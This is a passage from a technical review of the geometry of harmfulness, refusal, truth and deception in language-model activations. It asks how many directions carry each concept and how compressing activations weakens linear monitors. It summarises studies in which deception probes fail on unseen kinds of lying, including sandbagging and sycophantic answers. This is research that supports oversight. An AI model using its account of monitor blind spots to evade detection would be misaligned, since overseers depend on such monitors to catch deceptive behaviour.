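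### What the rank of 1 leaves out

The rank calculation doesn't subtract the average weight vector, so its first component mostly reflects what the 55 probes have in common. Whatever distinguishes weapons from racial hate is in the remaining 5% of the energy, which could be spread over as many as 54 dimensions.

Shah and colleagues clustered the weight vectors and compared the clusters with the dataset's own broader groups of harm. Agreement on the adjusted Rand index, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, averaged 0.0003 across layers and never exceeded 0.072. This could mean that the model represents all the harms alike, but with only ten prompts per category, the differences between the vectors could also be mostly noise.

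Shah and colleagues also found direct evidence that the first direction did not hold all the information. They removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes were almost as good, with an average accuracy of 0.87 and an AUROC of 0.96. Their weight vectors agreed with each other less than the original ones did. The largest component at each layer held at least 84% of the energy, but always less than 95%.

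An imprecise first probe would produce the same result even if harm had only one direction. Suppose harmful activations differ from harmless ones by a shift of 5 along a single direction, with a variance of 1 in every direction, and the probe's direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the true one. The probe then separates the classes by 4 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.998. Removing its direction leaves a shift of 3, which a second probe could use to separate the classes with an AUROC of 0.98. Probes fitted to ten harmful prompts could easily be this imprecise.

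The information about harm in the activations may still have a higher rank than the probe weights. A monitor that kept only the dominant direction would discard all the information that the second probes use.

### A larger sample and an untrained network

A shared safe set does not always give a rank near 1. In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, an informal research report, Maruyama and Pace also used a fixed set of Alpaca prompts as the safe set, with about 1,000 harmful prompts in each of seven categories. They computed a direction for each category as the difference of class means at layer 15 of Olmo 3 7B. The directions for violence, drugs and weapons, financial crime, and non-violent crime were close together. The direction for privacy violations was well apart from these four, and those for hate speech and discrimination were in between.

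Olmo's developers have released copies of the model from throughout its training, so Maruyama and Pace could repeat the measurement at 39 stages. Much of the pattern was present before the network had learned anything, when the AUROC was already about 0.9. An untrained network still turns different words into different vectors, so both the separation and the geometry at that stage must come from surface features of the prompts. When Maruyama and Pace rewrote the test prompts in different vocabulary, the early AUROC fell to between about 0.6 and 0.8. A later version of *Harmfulness directions in Olmo* adds that it stayed near the maximum for violence and privacy even with the rewritten prompts. The untrained network is a useful baseline for any count of harm directions, since structure that also appears there can't be evidence of how the trained model represents harm.

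Some later work chooses the rank by a preset rule. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, stacks probe weights in much the same way and keeps enough components to reach 95% of the total. *J-Anchor* (2026), which describes a jailbreak defence, keeps enough refusal directions to reach 90% of the energy but always keeps exactly one harmfulness direction. A subspace with one harmfulness direction is therefore sometimes a design choice rather than a measured result.

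### From one refusal direction to cones

The idea that safety behaviour might be one-dimensional comes largely from a 2024 paper by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They took the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts, and found that changing activations along that direction changed whether models refused. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeats the analysis and finds that the direction for refusing harmful requests is much the same across tasks. But harmless prompts that the model refused by mistake did not fit this pattern, and their activations were mixed in with those of prompts the model had answered.

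Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by numerical optimisation instead of averaging activations. They looked for whole regions in which every direction affects refusal in the same way. The regions are cones, which consist of all the sums

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and not all of them zero

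where the b's are N unit vectors at right angles to each other. A two-dimensional cone of this kind is a quarter of a plane. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They drew 256 directions from each cone to test it, and the weakest of these had less effect as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported more dimensions than smaller ones, perhaps because their activations are longer (5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model, against 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one).

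Five is a lower bound on the number of directions that affect refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all five towards the same target responses, and they say that other regions may remain undiscovered. The five directions are also not five separate mechanisms. Later layers are nonlinear, so changing activations along one direction altered how strongly a perpendicular direction appeared in them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore defined a stricter test, and several directions passed it. Two directions pass only if intervening on either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer.

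This kind of count has limited relevance for a monitor, because a direction that changes behaviour when a researcher pushes activations along it need not be one along which harmful and harmless prompts normally differ. Prompts can also differ along a direction that has little effect on behaviour. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) examines subspaces of increasing rank in OLMo-3. The component with the most variance between contrasting prompts was also the one most aligned with harm, yet intervening on it alone hardly affected the model's refusals or its judgements of harm. With more components, the effect on refusal levelled off at about 0.25, while the effect on judgement reached 0.66. A probe for harm could therefore use information in that subspace that the refusal mechanism does not use.

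### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to danger. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of prompts, including hate speech, help with crime, requests with missing information and requests for things the model can't do. Each category's direction was the difference in mean activations between 32 of its prompts and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, Google's instruction-tuned model, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. If every pair had a cosine of 0.5, the first component would hold 55% of the energy, and the effective rank at τ = 0.95 would be 10 out of a possible 11.

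The harmless prompts for ten of the 11 categories came from a common pool, as in the 55-category experiment, so a common harmless set does not by itself produce a rank of 1. If anything, it should make the directions look more alike than they are. The choice of benchmarks could make them look less alike, because all four categories of missing information or missing ability come from one benchmark, CoCoNot, while most of the safety categories come from two others. Joad and colleagues found that safety refusals cluster apart from these four, but differences in prompt wording between the benchmarks could account for some of that gap.

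Steering along the different directions produced similar behaviour. Joad and colleagues tested each direction on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the model initially refused half of each. At the strength they report for Gemma, every direction raised refusals to at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones. They describe this as a single control knob, but when a model refuses almost everything, the directions have little room to differ. Results at lower strengths were also broadly similar, with some exceptions. In Qwen-7B-Chat, for example, the direction for incomplete requests left the refusal rate for harmful prompts at its initial 50%. The 11 directions were also not interchangeable when used to weaken refusal.

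Measuring only whether a model refuses or complies can't reveal more than one dimension, however many the activations contain, because the outcome is binary. The wording of the refusals, however, did vary with the steering direction. The hate-speech direction produced moral judgements, for example, and the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) isolates this effect in Gemma by adding the harmful-content direction to the model's activations on prompts about itself that it already refuses. The model still refuses, but its vocabulary and framing change with the strength of the addition. The study uses random directions of equal size as a comparison.

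Joad and colleagues also broke the activations down with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Some dictionary entries were active across many kinds of refusal, and more were active in only one or a few. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* reports a similar pattern in how safety training changes Llama 3 8B, with one dominant refusal direction and smaller ones for features such as role-playing. These results resemble the model with a shared part and private parts. Taken at face value, cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 correspond to c between 3.2 and 3.9 out of 5, which would make a probe generalise well to new categories. But that estimate is for refusal, and predicting how well a harm monitor generalises requires c for harmfulness.

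### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Chat models receive a prompt inside a template, so a few fixed tokens follow the user's last word. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the template. They sorted prompts into four groups by whether the prompt was harmful and whether the model refused it. The refused harmful prompts and accepted harmless ones defined two clusters, and the researchers checked where the other two groups fell relative to them.

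*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that activations at the last instruction token grouped by harmfulness. Accepted harmful prompts were closer to refused harmful ones, and refused harmless prompts were closer to accepted harmless ones. At the last template token, activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. Slides for the paper report that in Llama 2, the harmfulness direction at the last instruction token had a cosine of only about 0.1 with the refusal direction at the last template token.

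Steering along either direction can make a model refuse, so *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* uses a test designed to distinguish their effects. The researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model should answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The second result is harder to interpret because "No" is also the kind of word that begins a refusal. In an online discussion of the paper, the researchers say that the refusal direction may act in a shallow way, by making refusal words more likely. Even so, the two directions clearly have different effects.

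Other papers also find that harmfulness and refusal are separable. *HARC* (2026) treats them as separate directions and trains models to couple them. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds that the change in activations that accompanies refusal has a cosine of at most 0.10 with the harm direction at every layer. The two classes were furthest apart along the harm direction at layer 9, by 0.95 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75 if both are Gaussian. The length of the refusal change grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, so PCA on a late layer could keep refusal and discard harmfulness.

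Mixing harmfulness and refusal can make a count of dimensions too low or too high. Suppose harm shifts activations by 3 along one axis and refusal shifts them by 12 along another. If a dataset contains only refused harmful prompts and accepted harmless ones, the two labels always coincide. The difference of means then gives a single direction, (3, 12) scaled to length one, and a researcher would count one direction where there are two. A harmful prompt that gets past refusal is shifted by 3 along the harm axis but by only 0.73 along this mixed direction. With a variance of 1, the AUROC for detecting such prompts is 0.98 along the harm axis and 0.70 along the mixed direction.

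The count is too high when a model refuses some categories more often than others. With the same numbers, if the model refuses every prompt in one harmful category and a tenth of the prompts in another, the average shifts are (3, 12) and (3, 1.2), which have a cosine of 0.59. The categories look quite different even though harm has the same effect in both. Joad and colleagues avoid this problem by using harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. But this makes the harmfulness and refusal labels coincide, so the directions they find may combine the two.

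According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. If this holds generally, estimates of c based on refusal are too optimistic for harmfulness. However, harmfulness can still be detectable when refusal fails. On persuasion-based jailbreaks of Qwen2, a classifier based on the harmfulness clusters was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text.

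### Intrinsic dimension of harmful prompts

The counts so far are of straight directions. Neighbour-based methods such as TwoNN estimate intrinsic dimension instead. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the TwoNN estimate for n points as

d = n / (ln μ₁ + … + ln μ_n)

where each μ is one point's ratio of second-nearest to nearest distance. If the logarithms average 0.1, the estimated dimension is 10.

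Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, applied a related method to malicious and benign prompts. They treated the tokens within one prompt as the points, and estimated dimension mainly by comparing the distances from each token to its second- and fourth-nearest neighbours. Repeating this at each layer of Llama 3 8B gave a short profile of numbers for each prompt. They then trained a logistic regression on the profiles of 3,000 malicious and 3,000 benign prompts, each 500 to 1,000 tokens long.

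The classifier's accuracy on three datasets was 0.94, 0.92 and 0.90, while Llama Guard 3 scored 0.64, 0.53 and 0.80. The classifier uses one number per layer, compressed from about two million for a 500-token prompt, and none of these numbers is a projection onto a direction. But the estimates need many tokens. On the second dataset, accuracy was between 0.59 and 0.68 for prompts under 500 tokens.

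It is less clear that the profile measures maliciousness. Viswanathan and colleagues found that, in ordinary text, intrinsic dimension rises as the model's next-token predictions get worse on average, and that shuffling a prompt's words also raises it. Jailbreak prompts are often strangely written, so the classifier may be detecting odd text. In one of the three datasets, the benign examples came from the Pile, a general collection of documents, so the classifier could have succeeded there just by telling jailbreaks from documents. A plainly worded request for dangerous instructions might have a profile similar to a benign prompt's.

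These estimates also don't measure the dimension of harmfulness. They describe the tokens inside one prompt, where the dimension is typically around 10. For the last tokens of many prompts, the estimate is about 40, mainly because the prompts cover many subjects. A set of harmful prompts could therefore have a high intrinsic dimension because it covers drugs, fraud and weapons, even if one direction separated all of the prompts from harmless text. Schulte and Rügamer's doubts about such estimates in neural networks also apply here.

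### From a count to a detection rate

The loss in detection from compression depends on the cosine between each harm's shift and the direction the monitor keeps. The table shows how the loss varies with this cosine for a harm that shifts activations by 5, when the variance within each class is 1 in every direction.

| Cosine between the harm's shift and the kept direction | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms |
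|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | above 0.999 | 99% |
| 0.7 | 0.99 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 57% |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 3% |

When the effective rank is low, a monitor that keeps only the dominant direction should work for most of the categories used to compute the rank, because their cosines with that direction must be high, though an outlier can still have a low one. A single direction can also work when the rank is high. If all pairs of categories have a cosine of 0.5, a monitor that keeps one category's direction catches 57% of another, while a monitor that keeps the average direction of many categories catches 88% of each, because its cosine with each is about 0.7. The same is true for a new category that follows the same pattern.

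Neither calculation covers a new harm that doesn't follow the pattern. Researchers could test for this by fitting the subspace to 54 of the 55 categories, measuring how much of the remaining category's shift lies inside it, and repeating this for every category. Each category would need its own harmless prompts, matched in topic and phrasing, because comparing every category with the same harmless prompts could itself make the shifts look similar. The activations should come from the last instruction token, and the harmful prompts should include some that the model accepted.

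## Measured dimension of truth and deception

Most estimates of the dimension of harmfulness came from comparing directions fitted to different categories of harm. Research on truth and deception has relied more on concept erasure. The resulting counts range from one to nearly 100 directions, and much of that variation comes from differences in the erasure method.

### Counting directions by erasing them

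The usual procedure is to train a linear probe, remove its direction from every vector, and repeat until a new probe does no better than guessing. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) developed this procedure to remove gender from word vectors and called it iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Each new probe's direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones, so after k rounds the vectors have lost k dimensions. This does not necessarily mean that the label occupied k dimensions.

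After Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network could still recover gender 85% of the time, so the erasure works only against linear probes. They concluded that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions. But Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, got the same protection against linear classifiers from a single projection along the difference of class means, where INLP needed 10 to 15. When they added random projections after that one, they reproduced INLP's other effects on the word vectors. This suggests that many of INLP's later rounds remove directions with no special connection to the label.

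INLP overcounts because it removes the direction that best predicts the label, which may not be the direction whose removal most weakens later probes. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) shows this with a counterexample for linear regression. The same happens in the earlier example of two axes with within-class variances of 100 and 1, where the class means differ by 3 on each. The best probe relies almost entirely on the low-variance axis. Removing its direction leaves nearly all of the shift on the high-variance axis, and a second probe can still reach an AUROC of 0.58. Removing the difference-of-means direction instead gives both classes the same mean, so the AUROC drops to 0.5 after one removal.

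Imprecise probes inflate the count further. In the earlier example, with a shift of 5 along a single direction, removing a probe with a cosine of 0.8 left a shift of 3. If every later probe is equally imprecise, each round leaves 60% of the remaining shift, and it takes eight rounds to bring it below 0.1. If the cosine is only 0.5, it takes 28 rounds. The label has one direction in both cases, so the number of rounds depends partly on how much training data the researcher had for fitting the probes.

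*LEACE* (2023) replaces the rounds with a formula. For an activation x from a dataset with mean μ and covariance Σ, the erased activation is

x′ = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Read from right to left, the formula first subtracts the mean and whitens the result. P then keeps only the part along the difference between the class means. The remaining factor undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts this result from x. Both classes then have the same mean, which is exactly the condition under which no linear classifier can have a lower expected loss than a constant guess. Among methods of this form that meet the condition, LEACE changes the activations least.

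*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still rank the classes after erasure, even though their means are equal. For example, if every honest answer scores 0, while 90% of lies score 1 and the other 10% score −9, both classes average 0 but the AUROC is 0.9.

LEACE can't show how many dimensions a label occupies either. With a yes-or-no label there is only one difference of means, so LEACE removes one direction however the model represents the label. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about a related erasure method, noting that a method that succeeds by removing one direction can't distinguish a one-dimensional mechanism from an eight-dimensional one. The paper studied whether the activations of five models distinguish correct from incorrect answers. Removing one direction cut the AUROC to between 0.48 and 0.51 in all five.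 Under INLP it fell gradually, with the largest drop in the first round.

The largest counts for deception therefore warrant caution. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had models argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions and trained probes to tell the arguments apart. INLP took about 20 rounds to reduce the probes to chance accuracy in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, and nearly 100 in one with 14 billion. The researchers interpret these as 20 and 100 directions related to deception. But probes on the larger models started out more accurate, so INLP had to lower their accuracy further to reach chance, and would have needed more rounds even if the number of directions were the same.

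Cho and colleagues counted the dimensions more directly. They learned which k coordinates to swap between the activations for a correct and an incorrect answer so that the predicted label would reverse, and repeated this for values of k from 1 to 32. The swap worked best with one to five dimensions and usually worked less well by 32. The decline probably reflects overfitting, since a larger subspace can always contain a smaller one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that five dimensions are enough for a single dataset, but it doesn't show that the remaining dimensions contain no information about correctness.

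### One truth direction, two, or one per task

The argument over how many truth directions a model has began with transfer between datasets. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported that a probe trained on one set of true and false statements could often classify another. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked their results against classifiers given only the wording of the statements. When trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, the wording classifier scored 0.49, while the published probes scored 0.97 in models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, so surface wording can't explain the transfer. But a probe trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones was nearly always wrong in the 13-billion-parameter model, scoring only 0.07.

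Probes also scored far below chance on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann found in 2024 that probes trained on statements such as "Paris is in France" failed on statements containing "not". Bürger and colleagues proposed an explanation the same year that uses two directions instead of one. A general direction separates true statements from false ones whether or not they are negated, while a polarity-dependent direction also separates them but swaps the sides when the statements are negated.

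Suppose activations have magnitude 1 along the general direction and 2 along the polarity-dependent one. True and false affirmative statements then lie at (1, 2) and (−1, −2), and true and false negated statements at (1, −2) and (−1, 2). A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction (1, 2). It scores true negated statements at −3 and false ones at 3, so it misclassifies both. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements learns (1, 0) and classifies everything correctly. In this account, one direction is enough for a monitor, but finding it requires training data that includes both kinds of statement.

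The second dimension may be specific to certain layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had used, each accounted for about 33%. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated, and probes trained on affirmative statements worked on negated ones. A researcher could therefore find one direction or two in the same model, depending on the layer. Poulis and colleagues also found that truth became readable in later layers for arithmetic than for simple facts, and that telling the model to assess correctness changed the probes' directions.

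Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that models have a separate truth direction for each task. They trained probes on seven datasets, including trivia, biology and school mathematics, to predict whether the model's own answer was right. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5 and transferred poorly to each other's datasets. The trivia datasets were an exception, with one pair above 0.7. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) found even lower similarities between three tasks in five models, with none above 0.31 and most below 0.17.

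### The truthfulness spectrum

Ying and colleagues argue that both sides can be right, because a model can have general and specific truth directions at the same time. They call this the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis. To test it, they built datasets of true and false statements of five types: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Another language model wrote about 1,200 statements for each of the first four types, and the 4,000 ethical statements came from an existing benchmark.

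The researchers added two unusual kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked Llama-3.3-70B science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a different answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer, which happened only 8.5% of the time. For expectation-inverted lying, they placed statements after a user's instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because false statements followed this instruction, they labelled the true ones as lies. They also included three existing tests of deception, which covered insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-playing.

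Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on. Those trained on the five truth types also worked well on each other's data, but scored around 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. On the inverted set, a probe that responded purely to literal truth should score near 0, and one that responded to dishonesty in Ying and colleagues' sense should score near 1, so these probes didn't respond consistently to either. A probe trained on the inverted set scored about 0.28 on the ordinary truth types. Yet a single probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each as the best individual probe.

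Ying and colleagues then used INLP to extract directions at several levels of generality. They first trained probes on all domains jointly and removed five directions. From the remaining activations, they removed three directions shared by the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional sets, and six shared by the definitional, empirical and fictional sets. Finally, they extracted four directions for each domain separately. The first general direction classified every domain with at least 0.85 accuracy, while the domain-specific directions generally worked on their own domain and were near chance on the others.

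These numbers are settings of the procedure, and the paper is inconsistent about them, since an appendix gives five, three, four and ten directions for the shared levels. The five general directions might be imprecise estimates of a single direction. The specific directions are better evidence, because they show that a domain's labels can still be read after the shared directions are removed. Some of the remaining information could still reflect how the other model happened to phrase its false statements.

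A separate experiment with LEACE supports partial sharing. Ying and colleagues erased one truth type at a time and retrained the probes. Probes for the other types still worked perfectly on their own data, but each stopped transferring to some domains and not others. Neither a single shared direction nor a wholly separate direction for each domain would produce this pattern. When they fitted a model of overlapping subspaces to the results, it assigned the most capacity to directions shared by three to six domains.

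### A cosine that predicts transfer

Low cosines between probes were a main argument for separate truths. Ying and colleagues show that ordinary cosines can be misleading because activations vary so unevenly. In their data, fewer than 100 directions held most of the variance, out of 8,192 (an appendix puts the figure at fewer than 200). Two probes can differ greatly along the thousands of other directions without this affecting their scores much. They therefore weight the cosine by the covariance Σ of the test data:

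cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) give similar scores on data with a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, because their weights differ only along the second axis, where the data hardly varies. Their cosine weighted by these variances is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) ≈ 0.83. Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which makes them look nearly opposite.

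In a linear fit across pairs of domains, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in a transferred probe's AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Definitional and empirical truth had an ordinary cosine close to zero, but a probe for definitional truth scored 0.99 on empirical truth. The low cosines between tasks in other papers are therefore weak evidence that models lack a shared truth direction. The same caution applies to the effective rank of the 55 harm probes, because it also treats every dimension alike.

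The R² of 0.98 is less surprising than it looks, because the weighted cosine of two probes is the correlation between their scores on the test data. If one probe was trained on the test domain and separates it almost perfectly, any probe whose scores correlate with it will also do well there. Researchers also need labelled examples of a new kind of deception to calculate the weighted cosine for it, so they can use the measure to explain a failure to transfer but not to predict one.

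### Post-training and steering

Ying and colleagues found that post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, separates sycophantic lying from other kinds of truth and deception in the model's activations. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The effect also appeared in two Qwen models, but only when the researchers penalised large probe weights much more strongly. If the effect is general, a probe that transfers to a kind of deception in one version of a model may stop doing so after further training, even though the information is still there. In the chat model, for example, a probe trained directly on sycophantic lying still works well.

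They also tested whether truth directions affect what a model says. They steered Llama-8B along each direction as it answered factual questions, and measured the ratio of the right answer's probability to a wrong answer's. Steering along domain-specific directions multiplied this ratio by about 1.05 on average, and steering along the general direction multiplied it by about 0.93. These effects are small, and a test of factual knowledge favours directions fitted to facts. The direction for sycophantic lying did even worse than the general one. Cho and colleagues' results match this pattern. They fitted a direction to one set of common misconceptions, and steering Qwen2-7B along it moved the error rate between 61% and 52% on held-out questions from the same set.

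In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) reports a sharper split between detecting lies and causing them. Probes trained on lies about geography separated lies from honest answers about science and history with an AUROC of 1.0, but adding the direction to an honest run produced incoherent text, not lies. This may be because all the lies used one role-playing template and all the honest answers followed short direct questions, so the probe may have learned to detect the template, as Nyoma warns. A monitor can use a direction that has no effect on behaviour, but it will fail when the template changes if the direction only detects the template.

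### Finding the general direction in advance

Ying and colleagues conclude from the success of joint training that general truth directions exist and that single-domain probes fail to find them. This is convincing for the five truth types, since probes for one type work on the others. It is much less convincing for sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, because joint training can succeed even when domains share nothing. Suppose the earlier calculation used ten unrelated kinds of deception instead of 25 unrelated harms, and shifts of 10 instead of 5. The average of the ten directions would separate each kind from honest text by 10/√10 ≈ 3.2, which gives an AUROC of 0.99. This direction would look general by the standard of joint training, but its AUROC would be 0.5 on an eleventh kind of deception with its own axis.

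Something close to this may happen in practice. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven of their tasks did about as well as one made by adding the weights of seven separate probes. We would expect this if the probes' directions hardly overlapped.

A fairer test leaves one task out of training and then tests the probe on it. When Azizian and colleagues did this, the probe performed substantially worse on the held-out task than a probe trained on that task. A more complex probe, built from 16 small neural networks, did no better. They also trained a probe on labels from the held-out task but restricted its direction to weighted sums of the other six probes' directions. It still performed worse than the probe trained on the task without this restriction, so a monitor that had compressed activations to those six dimensions would have lost information that no later training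 could restore.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found that adding a second dimension chosen on familiar data did not help either. They tested detectors on four kinds of lying absent from training, such as denying knowledge of a secret. Ordinary logistic regression averaged an AUROC of 0.47, and a probe restricted to the two-dimensional truth subspace averaged 0.48. New probes trained on each kind of lying averaged 0.93, but they used activations from a follow-up question about whether the model had lied, so this result doesn't prove that the activations from the original answer contained the same information.

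Cho and colleagues report more encouraging results. Probes trained only on common misconceptions scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other question datasets. Training the probes on three datasets and testing them on the fourth raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models, but scores stayed between 0.50 and 0.56 in three older GPT-2 models. These results may differ from those of Azizian and colleagues because of the labels. Cho and colleagues gave the models right and wrong answers to read, while Azizian and colleagues labeled whether the model's own answer was right, and signs of that may depend more on the kind of reasoning involved.

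Cho and colleagues also exclude HaluEval, a dataset of questions with passages and answers, from their average because its format is so unlike that of the other datasets. Probes trained on the misconceptions scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on it, though a probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. A new kind of deception could differ from a monitor's training data as much as HaluEval does from those datasets. Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may evade even detectors trained on very diverse data.

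## Experiments that compress activations and then test detection

Researchers can directly measure how compression affects detection by projecting activations onto a few dimensions, training a monitor on them and testing what it detects. A low score suggests that the compression discarded the information the monitor needed, provided the training data resembles the test data. When the training data comes from a different setting, the monitor may score poorly only because it relies on the wrong direction.

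### Deception probes on 100 principal components

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, ran both versions with the same compression. ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.) They averaged activations from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over the tokens of the model's response. Their training data came from role-playing scenarios in which the model had a chance to lie. GPT-4o labelled the responses, and discarding the ambiguous ones left only 59 honest and 172 deceptive examples.

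The probes were tested on three other datasets. In Insider Trading Report, the model acts as a trader and decides whether to admit that it used inside information. In Insider Trading Confirm, it has already hidden its use of inside information and is asked to confirm that it used none. In Sandbagging, the model is instructed to underperform on some tasks.

Yoo and Skapars rescaled the 4,096 coordinates to have equal variance on the role-playing data, ran PCA and kept the top 100 principal components. The table gives the AUROC of several probes on the two harder datasets.

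| Training data | Dimensions | Insider Trading Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | All 4,096 | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-playing | 19 PCs that a language model chose | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-playing | About 15 PCs that a search using test-set labels chose | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Same dataset as the test | Top 100 PCs | 0.936 | 0.869 |

On Insider Trading Confirm, the full-activation probe trained on role-playing already reached 0.874, and the probe trained on that dataset's own examples reached 0.950 with 100 principal components.

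The probes with 100 dimensions and the right training data beat those with 4,096 dimensions and the wrong training data on all three datasets. The information needed for detection therefore survived the projection, so compression can't explain the failures on Insider Trading Report and Sandbagging. The probe trained on role-playing mostly did not use that information.

Yoo and Skapars did not train a probe on each dataset's full activations for comparison, so we can't tell exactly how much the projection reduced AUROC. Since AUROC can't exceed 1, keeping only 100 PCs lowered it by at most 0.064 on Insider Trading Report, 0.050 on Insider Trading Confirm and 0.131 on Sandbagging. That PCs computed from role-playing alone preserved so much about other kinds of deception is encouraging. But 100 PCs is a lot here, because 231 examples span at most 230 dimensions once their mean is subtracted.

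### The search for components that transfer

Yoo and Skapars then asked whether a probe trained on role-playing would transfer better if it could use only some of the 100 PCs. They started with no PCs and repeatedly added whichever one most improved the AUROC on the test dataset. The probe's weights always came from role-playing, but they chose the PCs using labels from the test dataset. To limit overfitting, they chose the PCs on four fifths of that dataset and measured the AUROC on the remaining fifth. The search stopped after an average of 8 PCs on Insider Trading Confirm, 14 on Sandbagging and 15 on Insider Trading Report. Using only the chosen PCs closed 97% of the gap between the top and bottom rows of the table on Insider Trading Report, and 86% on Sandbagging.

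The search used those labels, so its scores are an upper bound on what choosing PCs might achieve, as Yoo and Skapars say. Nobody could run the same search for a kind of deception that had not yet appeared, because there would be no labelled examples of it.

Taking the same number of PCs in order of variance worked as well as the search on Insider Trading Confirm, but much worse on the two harder datasets. The published lists of PCs show that variance was a poor guide to which ones the search chose. Their median rank by variance was 62 for Insider Trading Report, 71 for Insider Trading Confirm and 46 for Sandbagging, while picking at random from 100 PCs would give about 50. By contrast, the 15 PCs that the role-playing probe weighted most heavily had a median rank of 8.

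The top PCs may still contain information about deception despite this failure. The probe's weights came from role-playing data, so they could be wrong for the new data, and a probe trained on Insider Trading Confirm gave its largest weights to PCs 4, 1 and 8. A fairer test would be to train a probe on the top 15 PCs using examples from the test dataset.

Yoo and Skapars conclude that a small transferable subspace exists, but their search could have succeeded without one. Suppose each of the 100 PCs separates honest from deceptive responses in the test dataset by 0.3 standard deviations, and the role-playing probe gives every PC an equal weight with a random sign. About half the signs are wrong, so the full probe has an AUROC near 0.5. A search that uses the test dataset's labels can pick 15 PCs whose signs happen to be right. Together, those PCs separate the responses by 0.3 × √15 ≈ 1.2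 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.79, even though role-playing and the test dataset have nothing in common.

Two of the paper's results fit this explanation. When Yoo and Skapars chose the PCs that best separated the Sandbagging classes but kept the role-playing weights, the AUROC fell below chance, as it would if many of the weights had the wrong sign. The search also chose a different set of PCs for each dataset. The two insider-trading lists share no PCs, and only five PCs appear on more than one of the three lists. With random lists of the same lengths, about four would. PCs can partly substitute for one another, so a common subspace is still possible, but the search is weak evidence for it.

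### A language model as the judge

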